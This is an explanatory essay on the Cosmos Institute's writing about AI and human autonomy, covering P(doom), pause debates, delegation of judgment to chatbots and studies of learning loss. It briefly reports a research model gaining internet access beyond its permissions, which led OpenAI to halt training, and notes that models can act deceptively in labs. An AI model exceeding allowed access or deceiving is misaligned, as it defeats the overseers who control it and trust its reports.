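# The Cosmos Institute's essays on AI and human flourishing

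## The institute, its publication and its "third way" on AI

The Cosmos Institute is a nonprofit in Austin, Texas, that publishes a Substack newsletter of essays on how artificial intelligence affects people's ability to think, choose and govern themselves. It also gives grants, supports fellows and runs seminars. Its founder, Brendan McCord, was chief executive of two AI startups that sold for $400 million, and he wrote the US Defense Department's first AI strategy, according to the Mercatus Center's *Brendan McCord*. He announced the institute in 2024, with the economist Tyler Cowen, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus among its founding fellows.

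The newsletter publishes about one essay a week. McCord writes many of them, and Alex Chalmers and Harry Law write others. Form Ventures' *Why "philosopher builders" are crucial in the AI era* describes Law as a former senior researcher at Google DeepMind. Guests include Seb Krier, who leads frontier policy at Google DeepMind. The Cosmos Institute's *A Letter, Year End 2025* (2025) reported over 17,000 readers, and in 2026 McCord marked 20,000 subscribers by answering readers' questions in the institute's *Can Old Ideas Survive the AI Age?* The audience is modest but well placed, as the collaborators on the institute's *research and fellowships* page include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft AI. In June 2026 the institute added a research group, announced in *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group*, and in November its Substack page still advertised weekly essays.

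The outlook behind these essays goes back to the Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, which McCord published in 2024, before the institute opened. He describes two camps that, in his view, dominate thinking about AI. The first, which he calls "existential pessimism", holds that AI may destroy humanity and that preventing this comes first. The second, accelerationism, holds that people should speed up technological progress with as few restraints as possible. McCord thinks both camps argue mostly about means and neglect the question of what a good human life with AI would be. His "third way" begins with that question.

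### The case against the pessimists

McCord finds three overlapping schools among the pessimists. One is rationalism, a movement that grew up around the blogs of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. Rationalists hold their beliefs as probabilities, use Bayes' rule to revise them as evidence comes in, and choose the option whose outcome they score highest. McCord calls this a narrow idea of reason that Plato, Aristotle and Kant would have found alien. He also thinks the method serves a goal, defeating suffering and death, and he doubts that people who pursue that goal are as free of the passions as they suppose.

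Longtermism gives great weight to the effects of present choices on the distant future. McCord's chief example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligent machine that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. McCord argues that focusing on this extreme case distracts from nearer harms such as isolation, propaganda and the loss of white-collar jobs. He also argues that the remedy could be harmful, since a world authority strong enough to control AI might look after people so completely that they had no use for their freedom.

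Effective altruism asks people to help others by whatever means do the most good, wherever and whenever they live. McCord reconstructs its case for working on AI as a calculation that multiplies the probability of extinction, *p*, by an infinite loss. Under this calculation, preventing extinction outweighs everything else, because *p* × (−∞) = −∞ for every *p* above zero. He objects to both the calculation and its moral premise. Effective altruists ask people to disregard distance, time and personal attachment, yet they keep the intuition that more suffering is worse than less. McCord asks why the amount of suffering should matter if nearness does not, and how anyone could weigh family love or courage in war against other goods on a single scale.

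McCord also argues that this camp is the best funded. His essay first put "total economic activity over the past 10 years" at $883 million, and an update raised this to about $1.5 billion to include previously unreported gifts. The figure comes from a map of schools of AI thought that a small team drew up for the institute, using money as its measure of influence. The total depends heavily on where one counts the money, because a foundation's grant and the spending of the group that receives it are the same dollars. Even the higher figure shows only that the pessimists have had generous donors. It is weak evidence of who steers the industry, since a single leading AI company spends more than that in a year.

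People in these schools would dispute much of this portrait, starting with the word "pessimist". McCord writes that rationalists and longtermists regard AI as a possible liberator as well as a threat, and many of them want advanced AI once someone knows how to make it safe. Bostrom's claim about intelligence and goals is also narrower than McCord's version, in which intelligence has no bearing on "morality, control, or alignment". Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He worries because he thinks intelligence matters enormously for control. McCord also says that Bostrom "recommends" a centralized world sovereign. In his 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", Bostrom argues that a world with very dangerous inventions would need stronger global governance to be stable, but he offers this as one consideration to weigh against the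 dangers of such power.

Effective altruists have a good answer to criticism of their priorities, which is that they have funded work on global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI. They disagree about whether "saving humanity in the infinite future" should come first. William MacAskill, whom McCord accuses of making moral problems seem to vanish, co-wrote a book on how to act without knowing which moral theory is true.

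The weakest part of the portrait is the multiplication of a tiny probability by an infinite loss. If the loss is infinite, every action that leaves any chance of extinction has an expected value of minus infinity, so the calculation cannot rank actions. People who make the argument seriously usually use very large finite numbers instead. More importantly, most of them do not think the probability is tiny. Yudkowsky puts it at 95 percent or more, and AI researchers in surveys put it at about 14 percent on average. A 14 percent chance implies over a billion expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, so anyone who accepts that estimate can conclude that the risk deserves urgent attention without counting future people.

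### Harry Law on P(doom)

Those estimates come from *Not Even Wrong*, an essay by Law that the Cosmos Institute published in February 2026. Law criticizes them, arguing that "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, is information about the person and not about the world. This is a better argument than McCord's because it applies to high estimates as well as low ones.

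Law begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could check the figure against the same records, and the next year's records could show it to be wrong. Estimates of P(doom) have no comparable check. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10 to 20 percent, and the investor Marc Andreessen puts it at zero. Law compares them to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the risk of heart failure anywhere between 0.1 and 99 percent.

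Law then distinguishes two senses of probability. An objective probability is a frequency, such as the share of coin tosses that land heads. A subjective probability is a degree of confidence, and the theory behind it requires only that a person's degrees of confidence be consistent with one another. Every P(doom) is subjective. Tying it to the world would require a set of similar events, called a "reference class", and human extinction has none. Extinction could be classed as a case of new technology going wrong or of a catastrophe befalling a species, and each description suggests a different number. Law, following the philosopher Alan Hájek, says there is no principled way to choose the right one.

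Law grants that some forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that when they give many events a 17 percent chance, about 17 percent of them happen. But they earned that record on questions with short horizons, plenty of precedents and quick feedback. He also grants that researchers have solid findings on particular failures, for instance that a model can behave deceptively in a laboratory. But they have no tested model for turning such findings into a probability of extinction. Epidemiologists had one for COVID that used hospital admissions to predict deaths, and they could check its predictions against the actual deaths.

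Law draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the odds can be calculated, from uncertainty, where they cannot. On this view, P(doom) expresses an uncertainty as if it were a calculable risk. Law wants researchers to make testable claims, such as that a certain training method produces deception. Law argues that institutions should act as they do under other deep uncertainties, by funding a range of approaches, preferring cheap and reversible measures, and asking for visible milestones before committing more.

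Rationalists disagree about this among themselves. On LessWrong, the movement's main forum, *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* takes the doubt further than Law does. It argues that unlimited computing power would not supply the missing evidence needed to tell one possible world from another, and that even a perfect forecast of every atom's position would not settle whether the result counts as "doom".

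People who use such numbers can reply that assessing a danger does not require a reference class of past cases. Suppose that no meteor has ever struck a certain planet and its astronomers see a body the size of the Moon heading straight for it. They have no past extinctions to count, yet they would be foolish to call the danger unknowable, because they can use physics to predict the impact and its effects. The example does not show that the same is true of AI, since the astronomers have a well-tested theory that connects what they see with what will happen, and Law says AI researchers lack one. The dispute is over how much of such a theory already exists.

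Law's falsifiability test is a weaker objection to P(doom) than he suggests. He asks what outcome would show that a 30 percent estimate was wrong. No single outcome could, but the same is true of a 30 percent forecast of an election. Unlike election forecasting, P(doom) has no track record, but a 95 percent estimate of extinction by a certain year would still be a bad forecast if humanity survived past that year. Middling estimates with no date can't be corrected this way, and those are the ones people quote most. It is also often unclear whether an estimate assumes that nobody acts to reduce the danger.

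The other reply is that governments already judge probabilities when they decide what to spend money on. A government that prepares for pandemics but not alien invasions has judged pandemics more likely, whether or not it writes down a number, and a written number is easier to challenge. Law concedes that findings on deception or capability are not enough to decide how much to spend on AI safety and how much on pandemics, and his list of prudent habits gives no way to decide this either.

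Law's essay also conflicts with McCord's. If no estimate of the probability of extinction is justified, nobody can call that probability tiny, which undermines the charge that pessimists inflate a tiny risk into an infinite duty. Law repeats the worry about tiny probabilities, but he adds that rationalists themselves recognise the trap, which they call "Pascal's mugging", and that the charity evaluator GiveWell has warned against taking such estimates at face value.

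### Whether a pause is impossible and unwise

Some people who fear extinction from AI want to pause the development of more powerful systems. McCord rejects this in *Introducing the Cosmos Institute*, the institute's launch text, published later in 2024. He writes that a pause is "not only impossible in an open society but also unwise", and asks readers to imagine a pause before Darwin or Einstein.

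OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause shows that a company in an open society can halt its most advanced work when it sees a reason to.

OpenAI's halt was much smaller than the pause McCord had in mind. One firm chose to stop for eleven days over a specific fault, and its competitors were not bound to do the same. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories continued. A general pause would need rivals in several countries to stop together, with some way to check that they had and some penalty for cheating. OpenAI's halt doesn't show that governments could arrange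 that. It does count against McCord's claim that a pause is "impossible", because he blamed the openness of the society. Open societies do stop dangerous activities by law. For example, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Competition between companies and between states is the harder obstacle.

McCord's claim that a pause would be "unwise" rests on a poor comparison with Darwin and Einstein. A pause on training the largest models would not forbid any theory or close any library. A stronger argument is that a long pause would delay discoveries. McCord mentions one such discovery in his 2026 answers, where he says a group of AI agents had raised from 593 to 604 the best known result for how many equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions. Whether such delays outweigh the danger depends on how great the danger is, which the institute's own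 writers say nobody can quantify.

### The accelerationists and the three pillars

McCord is more sympathetic to the accelerationists, sharing their belief that the future is open and their gratitude for what science and markets have done. But he says they have dropped the moral half of classical liberalism, the tradition of Locke and Montesquieu, who expected natural rights and limited government to guide progress.

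McCord argues that accelerationists face a dilemma. Some treat people as products of thermodynamics and AI as the next stage of a process that may leave humans behind. On that view, humans have nothing to decide. Others, including Andreessen, treat AI as a tool. A tool needs a purpose, but McCord finds no account of purposes in their writing, only a "material" philosophy that dismisses doubts.

The essay opens by accusing accelerationists in general of making growth and technology the sole ends of life, a charge that fits the first group far better than the second. The launch text more carefully refers to "some proponents". Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) rejects utopia and justifies its material focus on the grounds that abundance widens people's choice of how to live. A liberal can leave the choice of ends to individuals and still think that ends matter. Two years later,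 McCord comes close to saying the same about his own institute when he writes that it aims to preserve the conditions in which people can find their own path.

As an alternative to both camps, he favours gradual, decentralized reform over grand redesign, and he refuses to measure every good on a single scale, whether utils or dollars. Jason Crawford, a founding fellow who writes in favour of technological progress, supported the refusal to choose between the camps in *The Cosmos Institute launches*, published by The Roots of Progress. The launch text then expressed this outlook as three principles, which the institute calls its pillars, and named a patron for each.

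Truth-seeking, which the 2024 text calls "reason", comes from John Stuart Mill. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people need to hear a wide range of opinions to find the truth. McCord hopes that AI will help many minds work on a problem together, and fears that it will become an "autocomplete for life" that gives easy answers.

Decentralization means spreading power and decisions among many people and associations, so that no single authority's mistake binds everyone. McCord takes the idea from Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought that citizens in 1830s America learned to act together in voluntary associations. AI could make such groups easier to form, but it could also concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, or leave people in what Clark calls a "hall-of-mirrors culture", each alone with a reality of their own choosing.

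Autonomy has an outer side, which is freedom from control by others, and an inner side, which is the practised ability to deliberate and act on one's own judgment. McCord draws on Aristotle for the inner side and says it requires self-mastery, rational deliberation and courage. He thinks top-down rules made in the name of AI safety or fairness threaten the outer side, and convenience threatens the inner side.

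### Snell's objection and McCord's reply

The philosopher R. J. Snell welcomed the search for a third way but thought that McCord had not found one. In *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, Fall 2024), he responds to McCord's demand that reason "act as an umpire among the various competing views". Snell argues that an umpire who knows only the physics of a ball in flight cannot umpire, because he also has to know what the game is for. Similarly, he says, nobody can tell whether a use of AI helps or harms people without a "thick" account of the human good, one that specifies what people are and what it means for them to live well.

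Snell bases this on an argument from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*. MacIntyre argues that ethics once had three parts: people as they are, people as they would be if they fulfilled their nature, and the rules for getting from the first state to the second. Enlightenment thinkers discarded the second part, the *telos* or goal, which left them with people who needed improving and rules that no longer had a goal. Snell argues that neither reason nor McCord's nightly reading of great books can replace it. Reason without a tradition to work on is only a technique, and the great books contradict one another, so a reader needs some standpoint from which to weigh them. Snell recommends the Aristotelian tradition but admits that many people will prefer another.

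Snell is unfair to suggest that McCord treats reason as a mere instrument for reaching goals already set. McCord's complaint against effective altruism is precisely that it puts the choice of ends beyond rational inquiry. But Snell is right that the essay relies on words like dignity, excellence and flourishing without any account of what they require, so a reader can't use it to judge, for example, whether an AI companion is good for a lonely man.

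McCord gave his fullest defence of the pillars in 2026, in reply to a reader, Turner Halle. Halle had asked why the pillars were more than a well-packaged preference, given that China's AI strategy is also coherent and philosophical but starts from other premises. McCord conceded that the pillars are substantive commitments, but argued that they are also the conditions for holding any moral view at all. In his view, a moral framework has legitimate force over a person only if that person can genuinely endorse it, which requires the ability to reflect on it and adopt it as their own. That ability is autonomy, so Christians, Confucians and Marxists all depend on it. Even Jeremy Bentham, whose utilitarianism replaces individual judgment with a calculation of total welfare, had to use his own judgment to devise it.

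The other two pillars follow in the same way. A framework that deserves loyalty must be open to refutation, which requires truth-seeking. If nobody is wise enough to decide on everyone's behalf what is good, power should be spread out so that people are free to make mistakes and to leave.

McCord raises two hard cases against his own argument. The first is the Ash'ari school of Islamic theology, which holds that God's command, not human reason, makes an act right. McCord answers that a person who freely chooses to submit does something different from a person who never had the choice. That is true, but an Ash'ari can agree and still hold that the command binds them both. This tradition denies McCord's first premise, that moral force depends on endorsement, so his argument persuades only people who already accept that premise. The second case is the collectivist who says that social harmony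 comes first, because no life goes well in a disordered society. McCord thinks this is partly right, but replies that harmony is an imposition unless people have a say in its terms. This reply also relies on the value in dispute. He seems aware of the limit, since he calls his judgment that closed systems like China's are brittle "a bet, not a proof".

The argument from endorsement has another gap, which matters more for the institute's own worries. If autonomy is what a person needs to adopt a way of life, a monk who takes a vow of obedience has used it fully, and so has someone who decides after long thought to let an AI make most decisions. Endorsement alone gives McCord no ground to object to either choice. He needs the stronger claim that exercising judgment throughout one's life is part of living well, which belongs to a thick account of the good.

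McCord's reply answers half of Snell's criticism. He no longer presents reason as a neutral umpire, and he has a fair answer to Snell's preferred remedy: people of rival traditions will share the same AI systems, and Snell, who grants that his own tradition will not persuade everyone, does not say on what terms. The defence of the pillars still lacks an account of the good, though McCord gives parts of one elsewhere in the same set of answers. Asked what humans would be for in a world with superintelligence, he said their purpose would not change and described it in a list that Snell could mostly have written: using one's own judgment, shaping one's character, founding institutions, loving the particular people in one's life and reasoning about what is good.

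## Handing judgment to AI: the argument about autonomy and dependence

If someone decides after reflection to let an AI make most of their choices, the argument from endorsement gives McCord no reason to object, so he turns to Aristotle for one. In *Tool or Tyrant*, a speech he gave at the site of Aristotle's school in Athens, McCord defines autonomy as "the state of being free in one's mind and in one's actions", which again covers both its inner and outer sides. He thinks that using the inner capacity is part of living well. On this view, a person who stops using it has lost something even if the AI chooses well.

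Aristotle divided goods into those people want for their own sake and those they want as a means to something else. Tools belong to the second group. They supply food, shelter, medicine and free time, and McCord credits markets with supplying far more of this "equipment for flourishing" than Aristotle could have imagined. But a tool cannot reason or form friendships for someone, because these activities are good for a person only if that person does them.

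The Cosmos Institute's *In Defense of Self-Direction* draws on Aristotle, Tocqueville and Mill, and treats self-direction as a central human good that people learn by practising. A companion essay, *The Model and the Tree*, takes its title from a passage in *On Liberty* where Mill compares human nature to a tree that has to grow by its own inward forces, rather than a machine built to a model. The essay concludes that nobody can optimize another person's flourishing from outside, however good their information. A life in which an AI made all the right choices might be pleasant, but it would not be the person's own in the sense that matters.

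McCord's idea of autonomy is more demanding than the usual one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. Someone who follows good advice for reasons they accept can meet the usual standard, but McCord wants them to have done more of the thinking themselves. In the Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* (2026), he distinguishes autonomy from agency, the ability to get things done, and says that a person can have plenty of agency and no autonomy.

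McCord also denies that tools are neutral, arguing that people come to depend on them and that dependence makes people vulnerable. His examples in the Athens speech are writing, which Plato thought would weaken memory, and the automatic toilet flusher, which "removes the tiniest act of virtue". The flusher is useful as an example because hardly anyone minds that loss. Every tool takes some activity away from its user, so the fact that AI does so is not an objection by itself. McCord needs to show that the loss from AI is larger than the loss from other tools, or harder to undo.

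### Autocomplete for life

He tries to show both with the scenario he calls "autocomplete for life". He argues that people get better at judging by doing it and worse when they stop. Each choice they hand to an AI looks harmless, but handing choices over often enough becomes a habit. That habit weakens their judgment, which they would need in order to notice what they had lost. Most skills are easier to notice losing. Someone who can no longer do long division, for example, finds out the first time they have to do it without a calculator.

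In the Cosmos Institute's *AI vs. the Self-Directed Career*, McCord compares self-government to a muscle and says that people can lose the desire for it along with the ability. In *Will AI erode human autonomy, or help us preserve it?*, he describes how people might hand over more of their decisions. AI already finishes their sentences, sorts their email and picks the next song, and it could go on to suggest their next job, relationship or purpose. In *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI*, Johnathan Bi (2025), who runs Cosmos programmes with McCord, describes a very clever friend who already asks ChatGPT where to eat and what to text the women he meets on dating apps. The friend does this because the advice is good, and ChatGPT finds him better restaurants than he finds himself.

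McCord's example is an imaginary journalist called Elena. She starts by having an AI summarize long documents and sharpen her interview questions. It learns her beat and style, she files faster, and her editor is delighted. Elena "has never felt more like she's thinking for herself", but she now sees only what the assistant selects. Her rivals consult the same assistant and get the same consensus view, and the story that would have upset that consensus never gets written.

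McCord's historical evidence is thin. He notes that about 80 percent of free workers in the early United States were self-employed, compared with about 10 percent of Americans today, and asks how this change affected Americans' desire for self-direction. But he has no measure of that desire, and people who took factory jobs still chose their spouses, churches and governments, and founded trade unions. McCord himself calls autocomplete for life possible but not inevitable. He thinks people can break the habit by sometimes doing things the slow way, like a designer who still sketches by hand or a doctor who works through some diagnoses without the software's suggestions.

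### The case for deferring to AI

Bi's friend raises the harder question of why anyone should keep choosing badly when good advice is free. McCord takes it up in the Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* (August 2025), which begins with a meme about "Claude Boys", high school students who spend all day asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude what to do. The meme is poor evidence that such students exist. A commenter on the essay's page says he made the supposed Reddit screenshot by editing a real post about "coin boys", and the institute corrected its text to say that the story began on X. McCord says that hundreds of people online adopted the identity in earnest after the meme appeared.

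McCord's real target is a philosophical case for deferring to AI, which he builds himself from four human failings. People care more about one identifiable victim than about thousands of statistical ones. Their moral intuitions evolved for life in small tribes. They fail to coordinate on problems such as climate change. They also fail to satisfy their own preferences, since they overeat and fall in love with the wrong people. On this argument, if an AI could do better on all four counts, insisting on deciding for oneself would look negligent. The argument extends forecasters' "outside view", which means trusting base rates over one's own hunches. McCord says that Kant, Adam Smith and John Rawls also asked people to judge from an impartial standpoint, but expected each person to imagine that standpoint for themselves, whereas an AI supplies the finished judgment.

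McCord's main reply is that a life is not a set of outcomes. He argues that people become who they are by choosing, failing and learning, so an AI that removes these removes part of the life it was supposed to improve. He adds that loyalties to family and friends lose their character if a system decides how to honour those loyalties, and he repeats his objection to measuring every good on a single scale.

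This argument works well against the claim that people ought to defer in everything, but it has much less bearing on any particular choice. A patient choosing between two cancer drugs wants to survive, and what she might learn from choosing unaided is worth very little to her. McCord goes too far when he writes that other gains cannot compensate for lost autonomy, because people make that trade whenever they take pills on a schedule they didn't devise. His point about scales also undermines his claim, since nobody can say that autonomy outweighs welfare if the two can't be weighed against each other.

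Two of his other arguments need no special theory of the good life. One is that satisfying people's preferences doesn't prove a system's worth if the system shaped those preferences. The other draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that societies learn from many people trying different things. If everyone follows the same decision rule, this learning stops. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar loss of variety on a small scale in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). Readers rated short stories more highly when the writers had been able to get ideas from an AI, but those stories were also more alike.

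McCord does not name anyone who defends complete deference. He quotes MacAskill's remark that people should assume they have "almost no idea" what the best futures look like, and replies that someone so uncertain should not be confident in a rule for maximizing expected value. MacAskill would probably agree, since in *What We Owe the Future* he concludes from the same uncertainty that humanity should keep its options open.

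In an Oxford conversation that the Cosmos Institute published in May 2026, McCord asked Clark whether the Claude Boys were a harmless adjustment to a new world or a warning sign. Clark called them a problem, because everyone needs room to make their own decisions and mistakes, but he added that AI can give good advice. When he gave Claude the many pages he had written about his tense relationship with his father, it told him to stop discussing his father and go and see him. Clark thinks this was good advice, and that he could recognize it as good because he had already thought about the matter on his own. He worries about people who have no diary or other place outside the AI to form an opinion first. When McCord then argued for total deference as devil's advocate, Clark asked what people who turn themselves into automatons are doing with "the gift of life".

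### Law on temptation

In the Cosmos Institute's *The Last Temptation of Claude* (February 2026), Law doubts a claim that most heavy users of AI would make, that they know what they are delegating and could stop. He starts from *akrasia*, the Greek word for acting against one's own better judgment, and gives three conditions for it. The person must believe that another course is better and must be aware, then or soon afterwards, that they have fallen short of their own standard. There must also be a struggle, because someone who feels no temptation has nothing to resist.

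Law then distinguishes two kinds of akrasia. In clear-eyed akrasia, a smoker thinks "I shouldn't" while lighting the cigarette. In means-end akrasia, she still wants to be healthy but tells herself that one cigarette won't hurt, which hides the conflict between the act and the aim. Law puts the temptation of AI in the second category, because people excuse their use of it by saying that it is only a tool or that the core ideas are theirs. But the smoker keeps her judgment and can use it later to see through her excuse, while a person who hands their deliberation to an AI has given up what they would need to do so. Law therefore calls AI a "meta-temptation", a temptation to remove the conditions under which ordinary temptation occurs.

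Law gives the example of someone who asks Claude to draft an email before deciding what they think, then sends it unread. Most people would answer that they review the draft. Law replies that reviewing means evaluating someone else's words instead of generating one's own, and that people often find out what they think while looking for the words. A person who approves "I'm sorry but I can't make it" in an email to a friend may never learn that they meant "I wish I could be there, but." Careful reviewers may also become less careful over time. Law describes a gradual shift from rewriting drafts to skimming them, with a temptation at each stage to do a little less.

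Experimental evidence supports the idea that review is a weak safeguard. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set to favour one side. They were free to ignore its suggestions, yet it shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. The Convivial Society's *Your AI Is Not a Tool* quotes the stronger claim that a writer can reject every suggestion and still end up somewhere they would not have reached alone.

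Law's use of akrasia is inconsistent, though. He says an akratic person must be aware of failing, but the AI user he describes never finds out. That user's problem is closer to self-deception, which needs a different remedy. Law admires the Desert Fathers, the early Christian monks who went into the Egyptian desert to train their wills against temptation, but willpower doesn't help against something one doesn't notice. An outside check would help more, such as a friend's opinion or an occasional week without the tool.

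The evidence that resisting temptation strengthens self-control is also weaker than Law suggests. He cites the marshmallow test, in which small children could eat one marshmallow at once or wait and get two. A 2018 replication found that waiting predicted later success only mildly once researchers allowed for family background. Law infers from this that people can cultivate self-control, but the replication shows that upbringing matters, not that self-control can be cultivated. In 2017, Malte Friese and colleagues pooled experiments on self-control training and found a small average benefit, which shrank when they corrected for publication bias.

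Law's argument does not apply to people who think a given email deserves no thought, because they are not acting against their better judgment. Schneier (2026), in *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, offers a test for telling such cases apart, which he credits to another writer on AI. Someone who has to move heavy things across a room at work should use a forklift, but at the gym the lifting is the point. A student's essay and a letter to an estranged brother are like lifting at the gym, while a note confirming a dental appointment is like moving things at work. Law would answer that the boundary gets harder to see with practice, as "the email becomes the memo becomes the proposal becomes the argument". That is a prediction about how people behave, so evidence could support or contradict it.

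### What the experiments show

At Oxford, McCord asked Clark whether Claude makes people better thinkers when it is "not in the room". Clark described a project in which Claude interviewed 80,000 users about their hopes and fears. He guessed that the interviews had made them think, but said Anthropic had not measured the effect.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested similar questions in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics and then sat an exam without help. One group practised with ordinary GPT-4, a second with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld the answers, and a third with only their books and notes. Compared with the third group, the students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 percent better in practice and 17 percent worse in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version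 did 127 percent better in practice and about the same in the exam.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish the work significantly faster, and on a quiz afterwards they averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others. Within the AI group, programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored much better than those who had it write the code.

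Randomized trials of AI tutors from 2026 disagree about the effect of longer use. They are Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away*, and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* by Liu and colleagues:

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor | Mathematics scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
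| Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026 | 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Small gains, much like those without the AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, October 2026 | A US university, 30 instructors, sections of the same course with and without a tutor | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move them to about the 36th. The trials differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the different results with confidence. Teachers directed the sessions in Sierra Leone, where the stronger students gained most, and the Tennessee students seldom used the tutor at all. Given the Turkish result, supervision and design most likely determine whether students use an AI to practise or to avoid practising. That supports McCord's claim that skill depends on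 use, and it counts against the idea that AI inherently weakens people. McCord doesn't believe that either, and wants builders to make better tools.

The dependence argument is also about people losing skills they already have, whereas students and novices are still acquiring theirs. The best evidence of such loss comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help spot polyps. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Surveys provide weaker evidence still. Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), which covered 666 people, found a strong negative correlation between using AI tools and critical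 thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

People may not notice the loss. The Turkish students who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less. This is the most troubling result for anyone who trusts users to look after themselves. It concerns only a few mathematics lessons, though, and an exam soon showed that the students had learned less, while there is no such exam for choices about careers and marriages.

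Nobody has yet shown that small delegations grow into large ones in the same person. The closest evidence is Mrinank Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (2026). It describes users who let Claude pronounce a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and write the messages to send, in a passage Gravestein quotes in *The Great Offloading*. The study found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, more often where people discussed relationships, and users tended to rate such conversations highly. So some people hand over the kind of judgments McCord cares about, and like doing so. But because the study compares conversations, it cannot show whether those users began by asking for help with email. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or more, record what they delegate, and test how they deliberate without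 the AI.

### Delegation to experts

A specialised society depends on people handing judgment to others. One reader of *In Defense of Self-Direction*, who had some exposure to medicine, technology and academia, commented that outsiders never know how much they are missing, so they must either trust each profession or take time from something else to check on it. If autonomy comes from practice, the reader argued, people can learn it only in a few niches, and the reader questioned whether that was enough. A reader of the Claude Boys essay asked whether academics who rely on other people's findings should be called "Citation Boys". Cavalli, a collaborator of the institute, also doubts the ideal of autonomy, and in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* wants to drop the "fantasy" that humans are absolutely self-sovereign.

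McCord answers a related objection in *Greatness and the Machine*, asking whether every teacher is a tyrant in the making. He says a good teacher sets questions to prepare pupils to set their own, while the kind of power he fears leaves people dependent on it indefinitely. This distinction works for teachers but not for experts, since surgeons do not train their patients to operate and no one faults them for it. *The Model and the Tree* offers another test, based on whether a tool extends a person's deliberation or replaces it. A map extends it, while a chatbot that makes the decisions replaces it. But the same chatbot can do either, depending on whether the user asks it for a verdict or for the best case against their own view.

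The essays offer a better reply, which is the distinction between means and ends that McCord took from Aristotle. An accountant or a surgeon supplies means, and the client still decides what the money or the health is for. In his essay on careers, McCord says that AI is poised to automate deliberation about ends as well. AI also advises on far more than any one profession does. An accountant doesn't advise clients on their marriages, whereas Bi's friend uses the same AI for his dinner and his love letters, and it is always available and advises millions of other people.

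The line between means and ends is blurred in practice. A doctor who recommends one more round of chemotherapy is also judging how a dying patient should spend her last months, and people took advice about how to live from priests and grandmothers long before chatbots existed. Even so, this reply implies that a few niches can be enough, provided that one of them is deciding what one's own life is for. It also makes McCord's complaint narrower than his talk of flushers and "micro-abdications" suggests. Most of what people hand to AI is means, and he objects to that only if the habit spreads to ends. Researchers have not yet tested whether it does.

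## Paternalism, central control and bargaining by AI agents

McCord fears that a single well-meaning system will make the decisions people hand over. He explains the danger in the Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops*, named after E. M. Forster's 1909 novella. Forster's characters live underground in separate hexagonal cells, where a vast Machine feeds them, entertains them and carries their conversations. Vashti is content and trusts the Machine's Central Committee, but her son Kuno wants sunlight, grass and a life without supervision.

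McCord sees Vashti as living under what readers of Tocqueville call soft despotism, a mild, protective power that manages people's lives until they lose the habit of governing themselves. *Greatness and the Machine* explains why free citizens might accept it. They would rebel against a feudal lord, but a power that stands above everyone equally takes away their freedom without making them unequal, and Tocqueville thought they loved equality more than freedom. Such a power also removes what he called "forms", delays such as a jury's deliberation or a parliamentary debate. People find these delays a nuisance, but they exercise their will through them.

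McCord sees recommender systems and top-down AI governance as two routes to this condition today. He estimates that recommender systems shape about a fifth of people's waking lives, but doesn't say how he reached the figure. He also counts top-down governance among the threats to autonomy. The two have less in common than he suggests, because people still choose their own dinner, friends and jobs when companies are required to test a model before release.

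He also leaves out Forster's ending, in which the Machine breaks down, nobody can repair it, and its inhabitants die. Even someone who likes Vashti's life has reason to worry about that. A. E. Snow, a winner of a Tocqueville essay contest run by the Cosmos Institute, argues that Tocqueville's state still needed people who could work, vote and fight, which limited how helpless it could let them become. If AI takes over those jobs, the state loses that reason to keep its citizens capable.

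### Brave New Nudge

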